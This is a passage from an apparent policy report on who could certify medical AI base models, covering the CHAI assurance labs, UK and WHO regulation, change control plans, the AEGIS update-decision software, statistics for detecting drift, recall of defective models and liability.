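| Notified body | Can refuse a device its certificate | Strong on audits, less proven at testing models | Whatever the device maker supplies | Private, and clients can go elsewhere | Device maker |
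| Private assurance laboratory | None | Potentially high | By contract with developers and hospitals | Weak if clients choose it or its partners build rival models | Usually the developer |
| Hospital accreditor | None over developers, but much influence over hospitals | Strong on hospital practices | Hospital records, rarely weights | Free of developers, but dependent on hospitals | Hospital |
| Professional board | Over clinicians only, unless legislators extend it | Medical | None at present | Free of developers, but doctors may compete with the tools | Undecided |
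| Public or international testing centre | None, unless a law or a large buyer requires its tests | Depends on whom it can recruit | Could hold scans from many hospitals in one secure place | High, if it sells nothing to developers | Taxpayers, donors or a levy |

A regulator seems in principle the strongest candidate to run a certification scheme, because it can keep a product off the market. But the FDA lacked the staff and resources for the work, so the Biden administration became interested in private laboratories, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

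Patel and Blumenthal suggest a public–private board that could certify AI tools and withdraw certificates. Craven reports that they expect public–private partnerships to fund the work, and that organisations with the necessary medical and technical skills would first have to be developed. A board of doctors would have a stake in the outcome, since an autonomous tool could take over some of their paid work.

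### Assurance laboratories in the United States

The most serious American attempt at independent testing came from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include hospitals, technology companies and startups. In a December 2023 article in the medical journal JAMA, its leaders proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories". They argued that hospitals differ greatly in their ability to test AI, and that shared laboratories would reduce bias and speed up adoption, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Assurance labs urgently needed as healthcare AI expands*. CHAI would develop the standards and tests and accredit laboratories, at institutions such as the Mayo Clinic and Duke University, to apply them. It later spoke of about 30 laboratories around the country.

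Troy Tazbaz, director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, was one of two senior federal officials who joined CHAI's board as nonvoting members. Yet he said in an interview that the FDA had no authority to regulate assurance laboratories, according to Medtech Insight's *AI Assurance Lab Concept Leaves Potential Regulatory Gap*. If a laboratory passed a dangerous model, the agency could act against a device built on it but not against the laboratory. Congress could change this. It has already let the FDA run an accreditation scheme for laboratories that test devices for properties such as electrical safety, and the agency can remove laboratories from that scheme.

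Critics also feared that established companies would judge their rivals. The venture capital firm a16z argued that representatives of Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic drove CHAI's leadership, and that large companies would control which AI products reached the market. In June 2024 Republican members of Congress warned the FDA against outsourcing its responsibilities to a group that did not guarantee small businesses a place in its governance. Tazbaz and the other official left the board the following month.

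Suppose that Company A, the small company in the chest-CT case, had to submit its nodule detector to a laboratory at a hospital that was developing a competing one. The laboratory's staff would learn where Company A's detector fails, and every month of delay would help the hospital's product. Company A could reasonably distrust this arrangement even if everyone involved behaved honestly.

The plan also had practical gaps. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* reports that about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met in Las Vegas in October 2024, still undecided about who the laboratories' main customers would be, who would pay and how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest. At the time, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

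CHAI dropped the plan in early 2025. Anderson later told Fierce Healthcare that it had been a misstep, because hospitals wanted help monitoring AI after installing it more than they wanted help testing it before buying it. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. This suggests that hospitals may not pay for certificates, which would be less of a problem for a certificate on base weights because its main users would be device makers.

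### The BeeKeeperAI service

One service close to the original idea did open. In May 2025 CHAI certified a partnership between the software company BeeKeeperAI, Mount Sinai's medical school in New York and Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta to test models for chronic heart failure. The two schools supply patient data with identifying details removed. The developer's model runs on the data inside a secure computing environment, so the developer can keep its model private and the schools can control their data. This arrangement addresses the problem of access well and would suit a base model whose developer refuses to release the weights.

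The service's independence is less convincing. The developer pays a price that depends on the data, the time and the model's complexity, and decides whether to publish the results. Mount Sinai has also invested in BeeKeeperAI, its chief executive told Fierce Healthcare (*CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*). CHAI required services like this to disclose conflicts of interest, but disclosure does not remove them. The data come from only two institutions, so the claim that they are nationally representative is hard to accept. When the service opened, it had no models to test. Its chief executive said that some companies were already starting to sell their products and that another validation "could create waves for them".

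According to CHAI's *Assurance Resource Providers*, an assurance provider's tasks include making sure that the performance report meets parameters the developer has approved. This may only mean that both sides agree on the tests beforehand, which is good practice. But a developer that helps set the terms and can keep a bad result private has considerable control over what the public learns.

CHAI then lost its political support. In October 2025 the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, accused it of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body. They wrote that the government would not force taxpayers to fund assurance laboratories. O'Neill also called CHAI a potential "cartel" that could pressure startups into joining, according to *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* in Becker's Hospital Review. Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI.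 In February 2026 CHAI rebranded the programme that had included BeeKeeperAI, and one participating company said CHAI had told all the participants to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified.

If device makers had been relying on these companies' test results, the results would have suddenly lost CHAI's backing, even though nobody had found fault with the tests. A private certifier's approval depends on its reputation and business plans, which can change faster than a medical device does.

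Smaller projects have continued. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a laboratory to validate predictive AI for cardiovascular and related diseases. A medical charity with one specialty and a clear group of users may be more likely to succeed than a network meant to cover all of medicine.

### What accreditation schemes examine

Hospital accreditors already inspect hospitals for safety and quality, and the Joint Commission is the best known in the United States. In June 2025 it announced a partnership with CHAI to write guidance on AI and develop a certification programme (Joint Commission, 2025). It launched the programme in 2026 as the voluntary Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification. Hospitals that the Joint Commission does not accredit can also apply, according to MedWrench's *Joint Commission releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare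 certification*.

The certification covers a hospital's governance, safeguards and monitoring. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out that it "does not evaluate or certify individual AI products". Two other schemes that began in September 2025 don't examine base models either:

| Scheme | Who can use it | What it covers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission certification | Hospitals and health systems | Governance, safeguards and monitoring | Joint Commission |
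| URAC accreditation | AI developers and users, on separate tracks | The quality of an organisation's AI programme, including contracts, data and transparency | URAC |
| Consumer Technology Association standard | Developers of predictive health AI | Data verification, explainability, recalibration and testing before and during deployment | The developer itself |

URAC, a nonprofit, has accredited health organisations for 35 years. Its president, Shawn Griffin, told Fierce Healthcare that it looks at "the quality of the program, not the commas or the coding". The university could in principle seek accreditation as a developer. URAC might then find that the university keeps poor records of its training data, but it would not find that the model performs poorly on one manufacturer's scans.

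The Consumer Technology Association's standard excludes generative AI and model training. Nobody reviews a company's claim to meet it, so the association does not know how many companies use it. Its earlier standard for wearable step counters needed tightening because the industry found it too easy to meet.

Griffin said that organisations are unlikely to seek accreditation until regulators require it, and that regulators are unlikely to require something few organisations have. A voluntary certificate for base models would face the same problem. About ten organisations had signed up for URAC's scheme by the end of 2025, and more than 20 states had asked about it.

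These schemes could still help with the hospital's report-drafting tool in the chest-CT case, which might otherwise get no outside review. An accreditor could ask which base model the hospital used, how it tested the tool after fine-tuning and who would learn of a fault. It could tell if nobody at the hospital knew the answers, even without understanding the model's weights.

### The UK's trial and commission

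The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has worked with companies to try to learn what it needs before it rewrites its rules. In spring 2024 it launched the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox for finding where current rules fail. Its partners were the National Health Service (NHS) and the association of UK approved bodies, which do the work of notified bodies in Britain. The pilot cost £1 million, according to the UK government's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*.

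MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) describes the Airlock's second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and involved seven technologies, including AI that writes clinical notes. This phase found that generative AI devices without guardrails began to do things beyond their intended purpose, which supports Onitiu and colleagues, whose similar example was a thought experiment. It also concluded that the pass marks in a change control plan should reflect what matters clinically. Seven products are enough to reveal problems but too few to show how common they are. The Airlock also tests products against device rules and was not set up to certify base models.

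In September 2025 the MHRA set up a separate commission under the NHS consultant Alastair Denniston. It heard from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations a year later. Its central proposal is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to learner drivers' L-plates. A new product would first be used on patients under close supervision and tight limits, and would get fuller permission if it performed well. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, stronger enforcement powers, and a way for the public to look up a device's safety record.

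HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the early users would be healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. The commission also criticised how many AI products are put in the lowest risk class by their own makers, which allows the products onto the market without outside review. In its earlier call for evidence, 73% of respondents thought the current rules were not enough to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such calls usually have strong views, so the figure is weak evidence of what clinicians or patients in general think.

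The commission's announcement refers to "new AI models", but staged authorisation depends on supervised use with patients. The university's weights aren't used with patients until somebody builds a product from them, so the proposal fits Company A's detector but not the base model it was built from. The public safety records could help more with faults shared by products built from the same base model, if the MHRA required each entry to name that model.

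The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. The MHRA promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December and a full timetable by spring 2027, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). The MHRA has also invited applications for a third phase of the Airlock, and in November it announced a separate sandbox for mental health technologies. The commitment is only to explore staged authorisation, so hospitals have yet to see much change.

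### WHO's recommendation and public testing centres

The World Health Organization (WHO) comes closest to recommending official approval of the models themselves. Its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in several kinds of data such as text and images, advises governments, as far as resources permit, to assign a new or existing agency to assess and approve models and applications intended for health care. It also calls for independent audits of models in large-scale use, with published results for different groups of users.

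The words "intended for" would let developers avoid approval by adding a disclaimer, as they can under device law. The guidance doesn't bind governments, and many could not afford to assess a large model on their own.

Countries could share the cost of testing through an international centre. WHO's prequalification programme already does something similar for medicines, vaccines and diagnostic tests. It cannot ban a product, but manufacturers apply because United Nations agencies and many governments use its list when they decide what to buy. A testing centre for base models could gain influence in the same way if a large buyer such as the NHS asked for its reports.

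The United States has a small public project, but it concentrates on AI used in research. The NIH, the federal medical research agency, worked with MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, on a pilot laboratory for AI assurance. A public centre for medical models would need secure access to scans from many hospitals and salaries high enough to compete with AI companies for engineers.

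### Who checks the certifier?

In many industries, an accreditation body checks laboratories and certifiers before anyone relies on them. Its assessors visit, examine records, watch staff at work and return at intervals. They use standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC:

- **ISO/IEC 17025** is for testing laboratories. A laboratory must use suitable methods, employ competent staff and keep records that would let someone repeat its work.
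- **ISO/IEC 17065** is for organisations that certify products. They may not certify a product they helped to design, and the person who decides on the certificate must not have carried out the evaluation.
- **ISO/IEC 17021-1** is for organisations that certify management systems. One such system, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages its AI work, and a hospital could easily mistake a certificate for it for a verdict on a model.

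As an additional check on notified bodies, a national authority designates and monitors them, and experts from the European Commission and other EU countries join in assessing them.

Accreditation applies to particular kinds of test, so assessors need an agreed method to judge a laboratory against. Without one, an accredited laboratory could consistently carry out a poor test. For pretrained medical models, China's standard is a starting point for such a method.

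An accreditor could also test the laboratories that evaluate models. It might send ten of them the same chest-CT model, deliberately trained to miss nodules on scans from one manufacturer's machines, without telling them about the fault. Any laboratory that passed the model would have to explain why. Accreditors already compare laboratories this way for blood tests, and the method suits models well because every laboratory can receive an identical copy.

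### When the applicant chooses and pays

A certifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may lose clients. Even honest laboratories can produce misleading results if developers choose which results to publish. Suppose each laboratory rejects a defective model 90% of the time. A developer that submits such a model to five laboratories has a 41% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.9⁵), if the laboratories' errors are independent. If the developer can hide the failures, device makers will see the certificate without knowing that other laboratories rejected the model.

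European device law limits manufacturers' ability to look for a lenient certifier. It forbids them to apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and requires them to disclose earlier refusals. A scheme for base models could copy both rules and publish every result, including failures.

The best evidence on who should choose the examiner comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then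 polluted less.

Pollution readings are simpler than judgements about a medical model. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. But repeat checks would be easier for AI, because a second laboratory can run the same test on exactly the same model weights, whereas smoke from a chimney changes from day to day.

A regulator could therefore assign accredited laboratories and pay them from a levy on device makers. Twenty assessments a year, at the invented price of $300,000 each used earlier, would cost $6 million. The FDA cleared 295 AI devices in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review, so a flat levy would come to about $20,000 per device. Companies that train their own models would object to subsidising everyone else. Charging only companies that use somebody else's base model would be fairer, but the levy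 would then fall on smaller companies that cannot afford to pretrain their own.

Under this arrangement, the regulator would make the legal decisions and specialists would do the testing, which seems better than asking any one candidate to do everything. Access to closed weights and private training data would still require a law or the developer's consent.

### Would another country accept the certificate?

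Device makers that sell internationally would not want to repeat an assessment in every country. Regulators can reduce this repetition through recognition, where one regulator accepts another's decision, or reliance, where it uses the other's assessment but makes its own decision. The MHRA plans to expand both with trusted regulators, including the FDA, according to Newsroom America's *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). These plans concern medical devices, so a certificate on base weights would need a separate agreement.

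Accreditation bodies in many countries already accept one another's work, which helps a regulator trust a foreign laboratory's competence. However, the laboratory's patients may still differ from those in the regulator's country.

Suppose Company A's detector raises false alarms for 100 of every 1,000 patients without cancer in the country that tested it, and then goes on sale where tuberculosis is common. Healed tuberculosis can leave small lung scars that look like tumours. If 200 of every 1,000 patients without cancer have such scars, and the detector flags half of those patients and 10% of the rest, false alarms rise to 180 per 1,000. Radiologists then have nearly twice as many false alarms to deal with, even though the software is the same and the original test was accurate.

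A regulator could accept some of the foreign findings and check the rest:

| Finding | Could another country accept it? |
|---|---|
| File hashes and the history of the weights | Yes |
| Origin of the training data | Yes, if it trusts the certifier's inspection |
| Performance on different scanners | Mostly, if its hospitals use the same machines and settings |
| Performance for women and older patients | Only after a local check |
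| Accuracy of a finished device | Only after a local check |

The local check can be small. If a detector finds about 95% of nodules, a test on 100 local nodules would estimate its sensitivity to within roughly 4 percentage points, which is enough to notice a serious drop but not a small one. Drug regulators sometimes similarly accept foreign trials along with a smaller "bridging" study in their own population.

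Countries with small regulators have the most to gain from recognising certificates issued abroad, since they are least able to examine a model themselves, but they may also have the most reason to be careful. Queiroz and colleagues found no large collection of medical images from Africa, so a certificate issued in Europe or the United States would probably rest on very few African patients. A certifier could help by publishing results for each test site, with the age, sex and common diseases of the patients there, so that a regulator in Kenya, for example, could check whether any site resembled Kenyan hospitals.

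## Keeping a certificate valid when the weights change

A certificate covers the version of a model that the certifier tested, and few models stay the same for long. The university could release better chest-CT weights, Company A could retrain its nodule detector, and the hospital could edit the instructions for its report-drafting tool. Any of these changes could make the certifier's findings out of date, but they differ in who learns of them and who can prevent them.

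| Change | Who knows about it | Who can stop it | What should trigger a new review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer releases new weights for download | Anyone who follows the developer's page | The device maker, by keeping the old file | The device maker's decision to adopt the new weights |
| The developer replaces a hosted model without notice | The developer; device makers find out only by testing | The developer, unless a contract forbids the change | Any replacement of the model behind the device |
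| A device maker or hospital fine-tunes the weights | Whoever does the training | The same organisation | Any training that the certificate does not permit |
| Someone compresses the weights | The device maker or, for a hosted model, the developer | The same organisation | Any compression, with new results for each patient group |
| Someone edits the prompt or the documents the model consults | Whoever makes the edit | The device maker or hospital, if it controls who can edit | Any edit that could alter clinical advice |

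The last kind of change is easy to overlook because the weights stay the same. Suppose the hospital's tool uses a folder of guidelines to draft reports. If a clerk replaces the lung nodule guideline with an older edition, the tool may start recommending follow-up scans at the wrong intervals, and a check of the model's file hashes would not detect the change.

Hosted models can also change in ways largely unrelated to medical skill. Hall Render notes that an outside model may determine when a device refuses a request and how it formats its output. If the model began writing "0.6 cm" instead of "6 mm", software that reads the number as millimetres could record a nodule at a tenth of its real size.

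### Version pinning

Pinning means a device keeps using one named version of a model until the device maker chooses another. A device maker can pin downloaded weights without any special arrangement, but pinning a hosted model requires a contract because the model's developer has to keep the old version running. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate pinning and notice of changes now.

Pinning lets a company postpone a change of weights, but developers eventually retire old versions. If Company A needs six months to test a replacement and its supplier gives three months' notice, the company will spend three months either without a product or with one it has not finished testing. Pinning also delays fixes. If the university fixes its model's weakness on one manufacturer's scanners, Company A's customers won't get the fix until the company adopts the new weights.

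A certifier could reasonably refuse to certify a hosted model unless the developer agreed to keep the certified version available for a fixed period, perhaps two years, and to attach a version number to every output. Without version numbers, nobody could tell later which model had produced a particular report.

### How a change control plan works

American device makers can get permission for some changes before they make them. The FDA authorised the first change control plans in about 2020, according to Covington, and Congress clarified the agency's power to do so in 2022. The agency published final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024, as the Federal Register (2024) records. At the FDA's advisory meeting a month earlier, an official had described the three parts of a plan. For Company A's nodule detector, with invented figures, they might look like this:

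1. **Description of the modifications.** Company A states that it will retrain the detector on up to 20,000 more scans from the same scanner makers, without changing the architecture. The description has to be specific enough to test, and the changes must keep the device within its intended use. Company A should also say whether updates will happen automatically and whether every hospital will get the same one.
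2. **Modification protocol.** The company explains how it will collect and label the scans, retrain the model, test it and inform users. It sets the pass marks now, such as finding 94% of nodules overall and at least 90% for each sex and scanner maker.
3. **Impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks. For example, extra scans from old machines might make the detector worse on new ones, and the company must show that its protocol would catch this.

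The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Once the agency authorises both, Company A can retrain the detector, run the tests and release the new version without another application. If the new version fails the tests, the company keeps the old one. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* adds that the procedures should include monitoring in real use and a way to return to an earlier version, and that each new version needs its own device identifier.

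These plans suit a device maker's own retraining because the company chooses the data, method and date, so it can describe the change in advance. It can't describe a model the university has yet to build. A plan to "adopt the supplier's next model if it passes our tests" would have a protocol but no real description of the change, and its impact assessment would be guesswork. The old tests might also miss the new model's weaknesses, since Company A designed them around the faults it knew about.

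The argument that good tests should work regardless of who changed the weights is fairly persuasive for a narrow detector, and the plan the FDA cleared for a2z's triage software already lets the company change how it sets the starting weights. The argument is much less convincing for a chatbot, whose next version may fail on questions that nobody thought to include in the tests.

### How often companies have updated their devices

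Device makers used to retrain their products rarely, at least according to public records. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, traced 416 AI devices through FDA clearance documents up to July 2023. They found updates to 101 devices, but only six reported retraining on new data. Most updates added functions or widened the marketing claims, such as extending a fracture detector from wrists to ankles and elbows. The median gap between clearances was 17 months.

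The study could count only updates that appeared in a clearance document, so companies may have made smaller changes that nobody outside saw. Its figures are also old. It covered 567 approvals, whereas the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by September 2026, and change control plans have made retraining easier since the study. Its results reflect a period when nearly every substantial change needed a new application, so they are not a reliable basis for estimating how often companies retrain today.

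An experiment in the same paper is more useful for current policy. Wu and colleagues trained models to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays from one of three American hospitals, then fine-tuned each on 5,000 images from another. The models' AUC rose by an average of 0.075 at the new hospital but fell by an average of 0.176 at the original one. A company that retrained its detector for a new customer and sent the update to all its customers could therefore harm patients at the existing ones. This is a good reason for a plan to specify which sites will receive an update, and for a certifier to ask for results from the old sites as well as the new one.

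### The FDA's question about supplier changes

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA's 2026 discussion paper distinguishes three sources of change: the device maker may update its product, the model may keep changing in use, or an outside developer may update the base model. The possible responses range from a note in the device maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect, but the agency does not say which changes require which response. It asks how device makers should detect and evaluate a supplier's changes and, according to Covington, mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers.

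As a simple technical control, the device could check the version number attached to each output and stop if it didn't recognise the number. This works only if the supplier reports its versions honestly and counts a small adjustment as a new version. In 2024, Innolitics proposed to the FDA rerunning a fixed test every night and comparing the results, which does not rely on the supplier's word. Innolitics presumably has a commercial interest in this proposal, since it could build such systems for its clients.

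Other respondents have said more about general principles than about this problem. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants controls after sale to increase gradually with risk, without sharp cut-offs that companies could design around. It also asks the FDA to explain when shadow deployment would provide enough evidence. Shadow deployment would suit supplier updates well, because Company A could run the old and new versions side by side on live scans and show radiologists only the old version's results until it had compared the two. If the FDA made developers responsible for safety, as the provider groups in Vaidya's report want, that responsibility would presumably cover updates too.

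Contracts and shadow testing both require the supplier to keep the old version available during the comparison. The nightly test does not require the supplier's cooperation, but it detects a change only after the new model is in clinical use.

### AEGIS: four decisions and an alarm

A change control plan needs rules for deciding whether a retrained model is good enough. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, wrote such rules as software, intended to work with both FDA plans and the European AI Act's similar provision for changes that a company sets out in advance. Each time a company retrains its model, the system tests the new version on a fixed set of cases that nobody uses for training. It then makes one of four decisions:

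- **Reject**, if performance is below a safety floor.
- **Clinical review**, if performance is close to the floor or has dropped too far below that of the first approved version.
- **Conditional approval**, if performance is acceptable but the incoming data have shifted somewhat or a check such as fairness gives cause for concern. The company may release the model with closer monitoring.
- **Approve**, if the model passes every check.

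A separate alarm goes off if the model already in use with patients does badly on the latest batch of data, or if the data have changed drastically. It makes sense to keep this alarm separate from the decision to release a new version. The new version may be fit for release while the old one is failing, or both may be unsafe, in which case the hospital has nothing to switch to.

The researchers first tried the system on a model that identifies patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The fixed test set had 4,067 patients, and the safety floor was a sensitivity of 65%. They used ordinary hospital data for the first six rounds, then introduced problems to see how the system would respond.

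| Round | New training data | Sensitivity of the new version | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Patients from one hospital | 72.3–75.3% | Approve | No |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 80.9% | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | First hospital again | 70.2% | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme distortions | 69.7% | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | First hospital again | 82.4% | Approve | No |
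| 10 | 25,000 records, many with false labels | 42.8% | Reject | Yes |

The round 8 approval looks like a mistake. The rules allow a fall of 1.5 percentage points from the first version's 72.3%, to 70.8%. The system correctly sent the round 7 model to review at 70.2%, but then approved the round 8 model at 69.7%. The rules for shifting data also have a gap. A shift in 30% to 70% of the tracked measurements leads to conditional approval, and a shift in more than 90% triggers an alarm, but a shift in 80% would do neither. Both problems are easy to fix, but they show that someone should audit the decision software as carefully as the model.

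The second test used real differences between patients. A model outlined brain tumours on MRI scans from 200 patients who had already had treatment, and the researchers scored how well its outlines overlapped with experts' outlines, from 0 to 1. They required a score of at least 0.676 and no decline from the last approved version. The system rejected the first two versions and approved the next five as the score rose to 0.742, though it raised alarms on two of those five. The researchers then kept adding scans taken before surgery. The model's score on the incoming scans rose to 0.931, but its score on the original 200 patients fell to 0.698. The system rejected all five of these later versions, even though they all scored above the 0.676 minimum.

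This is the same kind of loss that Wu and colleagues found with chest X-rays, and here the rules detected it. But Afdideh and colleagues tested the software on past data, with illustrative thresholds, and did not measure how much staff time or computing it would need in a hospital. They also acknowledge that a poisoning attack could harm one group of patients while leaving the averages intact. As a possible defence, they suggest running earlier versions in the background and looking for sudden disagreements with the current one.

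Some of the thresholds are finer than the data can support. The researchers justify comparing point estimates by the size of their test set, but sensitivity depends only on the patients who have sepsis. If sepsis is as common in the test set as in the first training set (8.8%), about 360 test patients have it, so a fall of 1.5 percentage points in sensitivity means missing only five or six more of them.

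### Detecting a fall in accuracy

Suppose Company A checks its detector twice a year on 500 new cases. The first check gives an accuracy of 90% and the second gives 87%. The standard error of the difference between two independent samples, which measures how much it varies by chance, is:

√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

By the usual 95% standard, a difference has to exceed about twice its standard error, or 3.7 points here, for us to be reasonably sure it isn't due to chance. The observed fall of 3 points is too small. If the detector's true accuracy had dropped from 90% to 87%, this check would miss the drop about two times in three. To catch it four times in five, Company A would need roughly 1,800 cases in each sample.

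Rerunning the same 500 cases can do much better. Suppose the old version gets 450 right. The new version gets 20 of those wrong but corrects 5 of the old version's mistakes, so its accuracy is again 87%. The other 475 cases, on which the versions agree, no longer add noise to the comparison. The standard error is now:

√(20 + 5 − 15² ÷ 500) ÷ 500 ≈ 0.010, or 1.0 percentage point

The 3-point fall is now three times its standard error. If the two versions were equally good, 25 disagreements would split this unevenly only about 0.4% of the time. This gain in precision depends on the versions making mostly the same mistakes, as a lightly retrained model usually does. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 100 cases, and rerunning the same cases would be no more precise than testing each version on a separate sample.

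To detect a silent change on a supplier's servers, Company A could check the raw scores as well as the right and wrong answers. A nodule detector with unchanged weights should give almost exactly the same score to the same scan every night, so even a small shift across many scans would be suspicious. A language model may word its answer differently each time, so the tester would first have to measure how much one version's answers vary between runs.

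Rerunning stored cases cannot reveal a change in the patients or equipment, though. If a hospital buys new scanners, the detector may do worse on new scans while its results on the stored ones stay the same. A device maker therefore needs stored cases to detect changes in the model and fresh cases to detect changes in the patients or equipment. It should also keep some stored cases away from the supplier, because a supplier that hosts the model could end up training on scans it receives every night.

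### Withdrawing a defective base model

Suppose researchers discover, two years after certification, that the university's model poorly represents nodules near the chest wall. The certifier can suspend the certificate quickly, but this helps patients only once the companies that use the weights learn of the suspension and act. What those companies have to do depends heavily on how the developer supplied the model.

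| Task | Hosted weights | Open weights that others have copied |
|---|---|---|
| Find the device makers | The developer has a list of customers, though a reseller may hide some | Nobody has a full list, and copies may circulate under other names |
| Find the affected devices | Ask each customer which products use that version | Search device makers' records and any public register that names base models |
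| Stop the use of the model | The developer can switch it off for everyone | Each device maker or hospital has to disable its own copy |
| Supply a repair | The developer replaces the model once, and each device maker retests | Each device maker has to adopt the repair, repeat its fine-tuning and retest |
| Investigate the fault | The developer may hold the only copy of the old version | Anyone with a copy can examine it |

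Searching for the original file's hash would find only unaltered copies. An investigator with access to a device's weights could compare them with the university's, since lightly fine-tuned weights usually stay close to the original, but someone would first have to suspect the device. The hospital's report-drafting tool is the hardest to find, because the hospital does not sell it and may not appear in any register. The university could reduce this problem with little effort by inviting everyone who downloads the weights to leave an email address for safety notices.

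Switching off a hosted model at once is useful if someone has tampered with it, but it can also harm patients. Suppose Company B's product runs on a hosted model, and a defect makes it miss 15 of every 100 blood clots instead of 10. If the developer switches the model off, all 100 patients wait in the ordinary queue. It would probably be better to warn radiologists and keep the tool running until Company B has a replacement, provided the radiologists do not treat an unflagged scan as clear.

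A certifier should therefore be able to restrict a certificate as well as withdraw it. In the chest-wall case, it could suspend the findings that matter for nodule detection and leave the rest in force. Each notice would need to name the affected versions, describe the fault and include test cases, so that Company A could check whether its fine-tuning had already fixed the fault.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

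Since models change after authorisation, the FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The discussion paper suggests monitoring the device by repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for declining performance.

Innolitics argues strongly for the trade. A study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company that has no revenue yet. Monitoring can catch failures that no study would have predicted, and Innolitics thinks any serious manufacturer will do it anyway. The firm's clients would save money, but the argument about changing conditions is sound. Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego Health told the FDA's advisers about a tool for detecting COVID pneumonia on chest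 X-rays. In the summer of 2020 it changed a clinical decision for one in five patients who had an X-ray. Once COVID tests were easy to get, the tool became less useful, which no study before launch could have shown, and the hospital stopped using it by the end of the year.

Longhurst does not want weaker evidence before sale, however. He criticised the FDA for clearing a sepsis tool on past data that did not show whether patients fared better. That tool was apparently the Sepsis ImmunoScore, for which the agency did require a plan to manage performance after sale. He wants the FDA to have more power over monitoring and the authority to demand data on patient outcomes. He also thinks hospitals should be legally required to test and monitor the AI they use.

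The FDA may also lack the means to oversee AI devices after they are sold. Lenz points out that current quality rules require new checks when a company changes a device's design, but performance can decline without any such change. She thinks some of the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers. Existing guidance allows data collected after sale to fill certain gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports on AI devices in the FDA's database of injuries and malfunctions. The review judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing the devices' safety, partly because a gradual decline in performance does not count as a reportable event.

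The main objection to monitoring is that it finds errors only after they have reached patients. Suppose a device makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 cases and handles 1,000 cases a day. If clinicians review a random 1% of its outputs, they will take an average of 100 days to find the first error, by which time about 100 patients will have received a seriously wrong result. Testing the device on 3,000 past cases before sale would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such error without exposing any patients.

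How good the trade is depends mostly on how soon errors are found. A radiologist reads every scan that Company B's product sorts, usually within hours, so the company can learn about missed clots almost at once and the harm from each miss is limited. The FDA could sensibly accept a smaller study for this product, as long as it agreed with the company beforehand on which results would force the product off the market. Company C's product predicts who will develop lung cancer within five years. Monitoring may take years to show whether those predictions are right, so the company needs to prove them on past patients before it sells the product.

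## Who is liable when a certified model contributes to harm

Some patients will be injured however carefully certifiers test a model, and they will ask for compensation. Suppose that in 2028 a 52-year-old woman has a chest CT on a scanner from the manufacturer whose images the university's model reads badly. Company A's detector misses a 9 mm nodule, and so does the radiologist. A year later, doctors find that the nodule was cancerous and that the cancer has spread. Experts trace the detector's failure to the university's base weights, which a private body had certified.

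She could sue five parties. The table simplifies the law, which varies between American states and between European countries.

| Defendant | What she must prove in the United States | What she must prove in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Worse care than a reasonably competent radiologist would give, which caused her injury | Much the same, under national law |
| Hospital | An employee's negligence, or its own carelessness in choosing or monitoring the software | Much the same, unless the hospital made the software |
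| Device maker (Company A) | A defective design, an inadequate warning or negligence, which caused her injury | A defect that caused her injury, even if Company A was careful |
| Model developer (the university) | Weights that were defective in themselves, or a substantial part in building the device | The same as for Company A, unless the open-source exemption applies |
| Certifier | A duty to protect patients, carelessly performed, which led to her injury | Usually the same, under national law |

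### Linking the fault to the injury

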